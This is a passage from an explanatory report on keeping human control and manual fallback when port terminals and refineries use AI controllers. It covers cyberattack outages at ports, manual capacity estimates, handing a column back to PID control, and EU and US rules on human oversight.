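| APM Terminals, 2017 | Ten days to rebuild the group's systems | Work across the Maersk group | About 80% of the group's volume; no figure for the terminals |
| Nagoya, 2023 | Two days | Re-entering data | Some ships, but no containers arriving by trailer |
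| DP World Australia, 2023 | Three days at the gates, then a week of backlog | No figures | Containers from ship to yard, but not out by truck |
| Transnet, 2026 | About four days | No figures | No figures; refrigerated containers had priority in the recovery |

None of these operators has published how many containers an hour its people could move without the software, which is the most useful number for planning. The pattern at the gates still suggests that handing containers over to trucks is harder to do manually than unloading ships. A crane driver can unload a ship into any free space, but a truck driver comes for one particular container, and someone has to find it, check that customs has released it and record that it has left.

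A terminal can prepare for manual operation by regularly copying its container list to a computer that isn't connected to the network. Suppose the machines in a yard of 10,000 containers make 160 moves an hour. An hour-old list will have at most 160 wrong positions, or 1.6%, while a day-old list could have 3,840, or 38%. The list should also show which containers are refrigerated, hold dangerous goods or have customs clearance.

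Sharing a system between terminals saves money but lets one attack stop them all, as happened at Nagoya. *Inside the Transnet hack and how the port of Durban partially dodged* (Munks, 2026) reports that a Durban terminal with an independent operator avoided the worst of the Transnet attack. Separate systems are a likely explanation.

Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that on 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning isn't evidence that AI played a part in any of the port attacks. Greig counts the attack on Transnet as the third on a port within weeks, after incidents at the largest ports in Europe and South America. Diverting ships to a neighbouring port is a common response to a local failure, but it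 works less well if that port is also offline.

### How much can people move by hand?

A terminal can estimate its manual capacity from its drivers, its machines and the speed of the work:

containers a week = (driver-hours or machine-hours, whichever is smaller) × moves per hour / moves per container

In this invented example, a terminal has 40 straddle carriers with cabs, of which 36 are working at any time. That gives 36 × 168 = 6,048 machine-hours a week. It has 112 drivers, and each spends 30 hours a week driving after leave, training and breaks, which gives 3,360 driver-hours. A carrier makes eight moves an hour. The average container needs 2.5 moves, because it has to go into the stack and out again, and sometimes another container is in the way. The result is

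3,360 × 8 / 2.5 = 10,752 containers a week

or about 16,100 TEU at 1.5 TEU each. The drivers set the limit, since they can keep only 20 carriers moving around the clock.

Now suppose the terminal automates the work and keeps 40 drivers.

| Situation | Driver-hours | Machine-hours | Moves per hour | TEU a week | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual terminal before automation | 3,360 | 6,048 | 8 | 16,100 | 100% |
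| 40 drivers left | 1,200 | 6,048 | 8 | 5,800 | 36% |
| 40 drivers left, terminal operating system down | 1,200 | 6,048 | 5 | 3,600 | 22% |
| 112 drivers, but only 5 working carriers with cabs | 3,360 | 840 | 8 | 4,000 | 25% |

The first row is realistic. It works out at about 400 TEU a week for each carrier in the fleet, and the Port of Tauranga, also in New Zealand, handles about 430. Tauranga has 54 straddle carriers, according to PortNews, and handled 1.21 million TEU in its 2026 financial year, according to its *Integrated Annual Report 2026* (2026). Its quay cranes average 30.8 moves an hour, so two or three such cranes could keep up with the 64 containers an hour in the example.

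The other rows depend more on guesswork, especially the drop from eight moves an hour to five. A terminal could replace that guess by running one part of the yard from a printed list for a shift and counting the moves. When it counts its drivers, it should include only those who have driven recently, since a licence doesn't show that someone has kept the skill.

Overtime would help for a few days. If the 40 drivers each drove 45 hours instead of 30, they could move about 8,600 TEU in the week, but they would be driving heavy machines while tired, in a yard where information was already scarce. Clerks would also have to enter the moves once the system is back. In the third row, the drivers make 6,000 moves in a week, and if each takes a minute to enter, that is 100 hours of typing.

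Even a small manual capacity shortens the recovery. Suppose the automated terminal normally handles 16,000 TEU a week and can handle at most 20,000. If it moves nothing for a week, it needs four weeks to clear the backlog at 4,000 extra TEU a week. If its 40 drivers move 5,800 TEU during the outage, it needs about two and a half weeks. The yard also fills more slowly, so ships can unload for longer.

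### Handing a column back to the DCS

In a plant, the capacity for manual operation depends mostly on the board operator's attention. Before the learned controller took over the Yokkaichi column, operators adjusted its two valves about four times an hour. If each round took three minutes, the column took 12 minutes of an operator's time each hour. At the same rate per valve, the 13 valves on ENEOS's crude unit at Kawasaki would take 78 minutes an hour, more than one person could do. The real figure could be much lower, because conventional loops may hold several of those valves steady. A refinery that reduces its crew after installing such a controller should measure the manual workload before it has to switch the controller off.

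At Yokkaichi, switching the controller off largely means going back to manual adjustments, because the staff had failed to automate the two valves with the DCS. The fallback therefore needs an operator who has the time and still has the skill to adjust the valves manually.

Where a PID loop can take over, the DCS has to prevent the valve from jumping. Suppose the learned controller has opened a valve to 62%, and the level is 54% against a set point of 50%. With Kp at 2, the first term of the PID formula adds 8 percentage points. If the loop's base and accumulated terms still total 40% from the last time it ran, it will ask for 48% and suddenly close the valve by 14 points. The DCS should instead set those terms so that

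base + accumulated correction = 62% − 8% = 54%

The loop then starts at 62% and moves the valve gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and control systems commonly provide it, but somebody has to configure and test it for the learned controller.

A loop can start smoothly and still control the column badly, because engineers may have tuned it years earlier, before the heat exchangers fouled or the feed changed. Two loops that each work well alone can also disturb each other, so the operator may need to hand over one valve, wait for the level to settle and then hand over the next. The display should show both valves' positions over the past hour and how close they are to their limits.

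The reason for the handover also matters. If the operator distrusts the learned controller because a level gauge has stuck, a PID loop that uses the same gauge will respond to the same false reading. The operator would have to put the valve in manual and judge the level from the flows.

None of this helps if the DCS itself has failed or an attacker may have changed it. The operators would then have lost both the console and the control loops, and would usually shut the unit down with the safety instrumented system (SIS) and hand-operated valves.

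### Why stopping and restarting are dangerous

A plant spends most of its time near steady conditions, and engineers choose many of its instruments and alarm limits for those conditions. A shutdown takes it through unfamiliar temperatures, pressures and levels. As hot equipment cools, the metal shrinks and joints can leak. Steam left in a closed vessel condenses, and the falling pressure can draw in air or crush the vessel.

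Restarting carries its own risks. Operators have to remove air before they let in anything flammable, and water before they let in hot oil. A litre of water becomes about 1,700 litres of steam at atmospheric pressure, so even a small pocket can damage a column when it boils. Crews may also have to bypass some interlocks temporarily, because one that shuts the unit down at low flow would prevent it from starting. The equipment is least predictable during a restart, when more people are near it opening valves by hand.

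Losing a learned controller is a poor reason to shut down a column that simpler automation or an operator can hold steady. Reducing the feed can make the column easier to control. If an unexpected imbalance fills a vessel half as fast, the operator has twice as long to respond. But many columns stop separating properly well before the feed reaches zero, because the vapour rises too slowly to hold the liquid on the trays. The written procedure should specify the lowest workable feed rate and when operators should shut the column down.

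If they do shut down, they may not be able to use the learned controller for the restart, even after someone has fixed it. A controller trained on steady operation has little basis for setting the valves on a half-filled column that is still warming up. This is an inference, since ENEOS Materials hasn't described how it controls its column during a start-up. Such a plant would need more than one person who can start the unit without the controller, whereas Texas City had a single board operator on duty.

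## What do laws, standards and labour contracts require?

As of December 2026, no EU or US law specifically requires a company to keep people who can run its plant or terminal without a learned controller. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed human oversight duties, but they don't apply yet and may never apply to many refinery controllers. Older safety laws cover training, procedures and changes to a plant's controls, whether or not the controls were learned.

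| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of human control | Status in December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems or build their own | A design that people can monitor, override and stop | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | National authorities, and independent assessors for some products |
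| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | Safe control systems, and remote supervision of driverless vehicles | Starts on 20 January 2027 | National authorities, and independent assessors for some products |
| US process safety management standard | Employers with large quantities of hazardous chemicals | Training, written procedures and review of changes | In force | The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, or a state equivalent |
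| US Risk Management Program | Sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals | Much the same, with additions from 2024 | In force, but the government has proposed cutting it back | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Guidance by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners | Nobody | Human responsibility for safety, and a way to run without the AI | Published in December 2025 | Nobody |
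| US East and Gulf Coast dock contract | Port employers and the dockworkers' union | Limits on equipment that works without people | In force until September 2030 | The two sides, through their disputes procedure |

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer. A refinery that trains its own controller would be both a provider and a deployer under these definitions, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

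The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. For a learned column controller, the provider might have to tell board operators which feeds and temperatures the training covered. An alarm on unusual valve movements would help operators notice anomalies.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. This is probably the weakest duty, because knowing about it doesn't give a busy operator more time to check. A provider could perhaps comply by adding a page to the manual, though simulator runs in which the controller makes a wrong move would be more useful.

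Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the tools available. For a neural network, a display of recent valve movements and the level they should produce might be enough, since this duty can't sensibly require a full explanation of each move.

The provider must also let overseers ignore or override the system in any situation. The operators at Yokkaichi could do this, but some phoned to ask whether they were allowed to. Article 26 of the Act deals with that problem by requiring the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

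Overseers need a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". When a column's controller is stopped, a PID loop or a person has to take over the valves for the stop to be safe. Somebody also has to test the button, because it may not be connected, as happened at Buncefield.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover authority, information, skill and a means of intervention, which are four of the five practical conditions for control. Neither mentions the fifth, time. A provider could give an operator good displays and a working override, but only two minutes to do a job that takes twelve. A regulator could still object that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system. Technical standards may eventually define "effectively" more precisely, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed these duties.

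### Is a refinery controller high-risk?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The relevant list of uses covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't name oil refining, chemicals or ports.

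The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the European Commission's draft guidance on this list. To qualify as high-risk under the list, a system must directly protect the physical infrastructure, and the government must have designated the company using it as a critical entity. An AI shutdown system at a plant that supplies gas might meet both conditions, but software that only saves energy would not. A controller that saves steam on a refinery column is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk under this list.

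The product route is harder to judge. It covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, but only if the product needs an independent assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that predicts a runaway rise in pressure and triggers a shutdown.

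An optimiser can also be a safety component if its failure endangers people. The draft's example is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, where a fault could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps this test. It exempts AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

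A refinery could reasonably argue that the safety instrumented system (SIS) would prevent any harm from the controller, but an SIS can fail. Suppose dangerous upsets from other causes happen 0.1 times a year and the SIS fails 1 time in 100, so accidents happen 0.001 times a year. If the learned controller adds another 0.1 upsets a year, the accident frequency doubles to 0.002. The draft describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard", so the controller might qualify. The refinery would have a better case if the learned controller replaced a conventional one that caused just as many upsets.

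EU pressure-equipment law covers vessels and assemblies that manufacturers sell, but generally not a plant that its user assembles on site, so a controller that a refinery connects to a 20-year-old column may not legally be part of any product. However, the draft allows software updates and add-ons to count. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May, before the amendments, so it is only a guide to how regulators might decide.

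A European refinery not covered by Article 14 must still follow the Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major chemical accidents. The directive requires a safety management system that covers training, alarm management and changes to the plant, and national authorities inspect the sites. It has no equivalent of Article 14's list for learned controllers, but it gives inspectors a reason to ask about such controllers.

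### Why a crane follows a different path

Cranes are machinery, and before July 2026 the AI Act's requirements would have applied directly to a high-risk AI system in a machine. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act that covers products to which most of the Act's provisions, including Articles 14 and 26, don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

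The instruction to the Commission covers the design requirements, including Article 14, as well as quality management, records, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It doesn't mention Article 26. A crane manufacturer may therefore have to make the AI easy to override, while the terminal has no duty under the AI Act to give its remote crane operators the authority to override it, unless another rule imposes one. General EU workplace law already requires employers to train people who use work equipment, but that requirement is less specific.

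Most crane software won't be high-risk. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories that need independent assessment, and ordinary container cranes aren't among them. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and another is machinery with such systems built in (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

Suppose a crane uses one trained network to land containers and another to detect people and stop the crane. The people detector performs a safety function, and EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk body, cites a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that could fall under both laws. The landing network is meant to save time. If it were the only AI on the crane, the crane would probably not need an independent assessment, so the network wouldn't be high-risk even though a bad landing could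 crush someone. The manufacturer would still have to assess that danger under the general machinery rules.

It also isn't clear what "self-evolving" means. If it covers only software that keeps learning in use, a manufacturer could avoid independent assessment by freezing the network before delivery. The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the broader view that a frozen network counts because its behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells this kind of assessment, so it would benefit from the broader reading. But that reading makes sense for safety, because a people detector with a frozen network can still miss someone in a situation its training didn't cover.

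The Machinery Regulation's own requirements matter more for driverless carriers. A supervisor must be able to see what an autonomous vehicle is doing, stop it remotely and move it to a safe position, and the vehicle must alert the supervisor to danger. The regulation doesn't say how many vehicles one person may supervise. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly memo, and machines on the market by then stay under the old rules.

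### What US law requires of operators

OSHA's process safety management standard applies to processes with more than a set quantity of listed toxic or reactive chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. It dates from 1992 and doesn't mention AI, but several of its requirements fit a learned controller well.

The employer must have written procedures for startup, normal operation and shutdown. The procedures must state which conditions require an emergency shutdown and make qualified operators responsible for it. They must also give the operating limits, what happens if the process goes outside them, and how to bring it back within them. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are up to date.

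The standard requires employers to train operators before they start, give them a refresher at least every three years, or more often if necessary, and check that they understood the training. It doesn't require a minimum amount of manual running or a timed response to a simulated fault, so an operator could pass a written test every three years and still be out of practice.

Before changing technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must review the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts. This rule doesn't guarantee that operators get the right information. At Toledo, nobody had told the board operators that a new gauge changed the level at which water would spill into the naphtha, which is the kind of mistake the rule is meant to prevent.

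OSHA's standard also requires employers to investigate near misses that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on actual harm or disruption, so an overflow that operators stop in time might not count as one, even though it could be the best warning a company gets about a learned controller.

The EPA's Risk Management Program applies to owners and operators of sites with hazardous chemicals, and also aims to protect the surrounding community. For the most hazardous processes, its rules on procedures, training and changes closely follow OSHA's. In 2024 the EPA expanded the program, in part by requiring employers to let workers refuse dangerous tasks and let qualified operators shut down a unit. Companies have until May 2027 to comply with that requirement.

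The current administration wants to reverse much of this. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published in February, proposes changing the 2024 additions. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reports that the proposal covers 14 issues, would rescind several of the most significant additions, and would bring the program closer to OSHA's standard. The comment period had closed by August, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of 2026. The existing rule remains law until a final rule takes effect. The 2024 shutdown provision may not survive, but the proposal is not mainly about the older requirements on training and changes.

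The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't fine a company or order it to change anything. The White House's 2026 budget proposed closing the Board by the end of September 2026, which required approval from Congress. OSHA and the EPA can enforce their rules without the Board, but its reports on Toledo and Texas City are among the best public accounts of how operators lose control. Without an independent investigator, companies running learned controllers would have fewer detailed accident reports to learn from.

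### Does retraining count as a change?

Each law treats retraining differently.

| Rule | Which changes count | Does retraining count? |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's standard | Changes to technology, equipment or procedures, except replacements that meet the same design specification | It should |
| AI Act, for a system already assessed | Changes the provider didn't plan in the original assessment that affect compliance, or a change of purpose | Only if the provider hadn't planned for it, or the purpose changes |
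| AI Act, for a system in use before the duties start | "Significant changes" to the design | Unclear |
| Machinery Regulation | Unplanned changes that add risk and require certain new protective measures | Often not |

Under OSHA's standard, a retrained controller is probably not a like-for-like replacement, even if it moves the same valves within the same limits. It may respond differently to the same process upset, and OSHA's non-binding guidance in an appendix to the standard lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes.

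The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines substantial changes more narrowly. A digital change counts as substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new guards or protective devices that affect the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. If retraining makes a crane swing its load slightly closer to a walkway, but the existing barriers are still adequate, the change may not be substantial.

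The AI Act could discourage useful retraining. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the product route, and most systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A refinery with an old controller that performs poorly in hot weather might put off retraining it to avoid a new assessment. Other units of the same type and model can be sold after these dates without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. It's unclear how this applies to a product like Yokogawa's, which engineers train separately for each column.

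A company can review a retrained controller fairly quickly. Suppose engineers test the old and new versions on 10,000 recorded situations from the column, and the valve settings differ by more than five percentage points in 200 of them. If 150 of those occurred at low feed rates, the engineers know where to look first. They should then run both versions in a simulator, because a different valve setting leads to situations that aren't in the records. A controller that retrained itself every night would need this review every day, which is a good reason to freeze it between planned updates.

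### Government advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise companies to understand how the AI can fail, consider whether a simpler tool would do, test the AI before use, and keep human oversight and a way to run without AI. The agencies also warn that operators can lose skills by relying on AI, and that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions.

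The guidance comes closer than any of the laws to addressing the problems of a learned controller in a control room. It treats fallback and lost skills as parts of the same problem, whereas the AI Act deals mostly with system design. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no thresholds, so a company could say it follows it after one classroom course and one test of the stop button. A buyer could make the guidance more useful by putting specific tests in the supply contract, such as showing that an operator can take over the column within ten minutes during an alarm flood.

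Honeywell's approach is consistent with the warning about language models as long as experts verify the instructions its software drafts. If a plant accepted the instructions without review, the language model would in effect be making the safety decisions.

### Clauses that protect jobs and clauses that protect control

The main dock contract on the US East and Gulf coasts keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and sets conditions for introducing semi-automated cranes, reportedly including extra union jobs when a port adds them. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, ratified the contract in February 2025, after a three-day strike in October 2024. It runs until 30 September 2030.

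Employers argued that they need new technology to move more cargo through ports that have little room to expand. They can also point to the fall in injuries that one operator reported to GAO after automating its cranes. The union argued that automation takes away well-paid jobs, isn't reliably faster, and leaves ports more exposed to cyberattacks. GAO's interviews gave mixed evidence on productivity. Cyberattacks have disabled computer systems at several ports, but they also disrupted terminals with human drivers, so keeping drivers is only a partial defence.

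A labour contract can protect jobs without preserving human control. It can require a person at every desk and still let each one supervise 25 cranes, or guarantee employment to 40 drivers without giving any of them time to drive. A jobs clause can also protect control unintentionally. In the earlier example of an automated terminal, 40 drivers could move about a third of the original volume manually, and a clause that kept more drivers employed and practised at driving would raise that share.

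Clauses written to protect human control might instead limit how busy operators can be, require regular paid practice, and promise that nobody will be punished for an unnecessary emergency stop. In the earlier example of 32 cranes, a workload limit of 80% would require three people at the desks and a fourth to cover breaks. Such a limit would cost less than a ban on automation and would also apply to equipment not yet invented. But the union would have to accept that the limit would allow fewer jobs if the cranes became more reliable, and employers would have to share their records of exceptions.

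Australian law says enterprise agreements must require the employer to consult workers about major changes, which usually include new technology. Consultation gives crane drivers a chance to raise problems with camera views or workloads before a terminal moves them to desks, but the employer can go ahead even if they object.

The EU's AI Act explicitly allows collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does. A works council or union could therefore negotiate duties that Article 26 might not impose on terminals, such as giving workers the authority to override the AI.

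### One column and one crane desk

Suppose that in March 2027 a Texas refinery puts a learned controller on a distillation column and an EU terminal opens a remote crane desk. The cranes use a trained network to land containers, and conventional sensors stop the cranes if someone comes too close. The table shows how far the rules secure each of the five conditions for control.

| Condition | Column controller in Texas | Crane desk in the EU |
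|---|---|---|
| Authority | Procedures must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown; the EPA's 2024 provision may not survive | No specific duty to let operators override the landing software |
| Information | Written operating limits, but no rule on showing how far the controller has moved the valves | The manufacturer must provide instructions and deal with known hazards |
| Time | No required test of how long a takeover takes | No limit on cranes per operator |
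| Skill | A refresher at least every three years | Training, but no set amount of practice |
| Means of intervention | Emergency shutdown procedures, but no specific duty to keep a PID fallback | An emergency stop, but no duty to keep moving containers if the network fails |

The refinery's controller would be in use before August 2028, so even if the refinery were in the EU and the controller counted as high-risk, Article 14 wouldn't apply until the design changed significantly. If the crane desk were in the United States, OSHA's marine terminal rules would require the employer to let only competent people operate the cranes, but wouldn't limit the number of cranes.

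In both cases, the largest gap in the requirements concerns time, and a regulator could close it without special rules for AI. The regulator could require companies to measure how long operators take to deal with an unexpected fault, on an ordinary shift and on a bad one, and compare the result with the time available before harm occurs. The refinery would run this test on a simulator, and the terminal would run it by stopping several cranes at once. Inspectors could check the recorded times without understanding the neural network.
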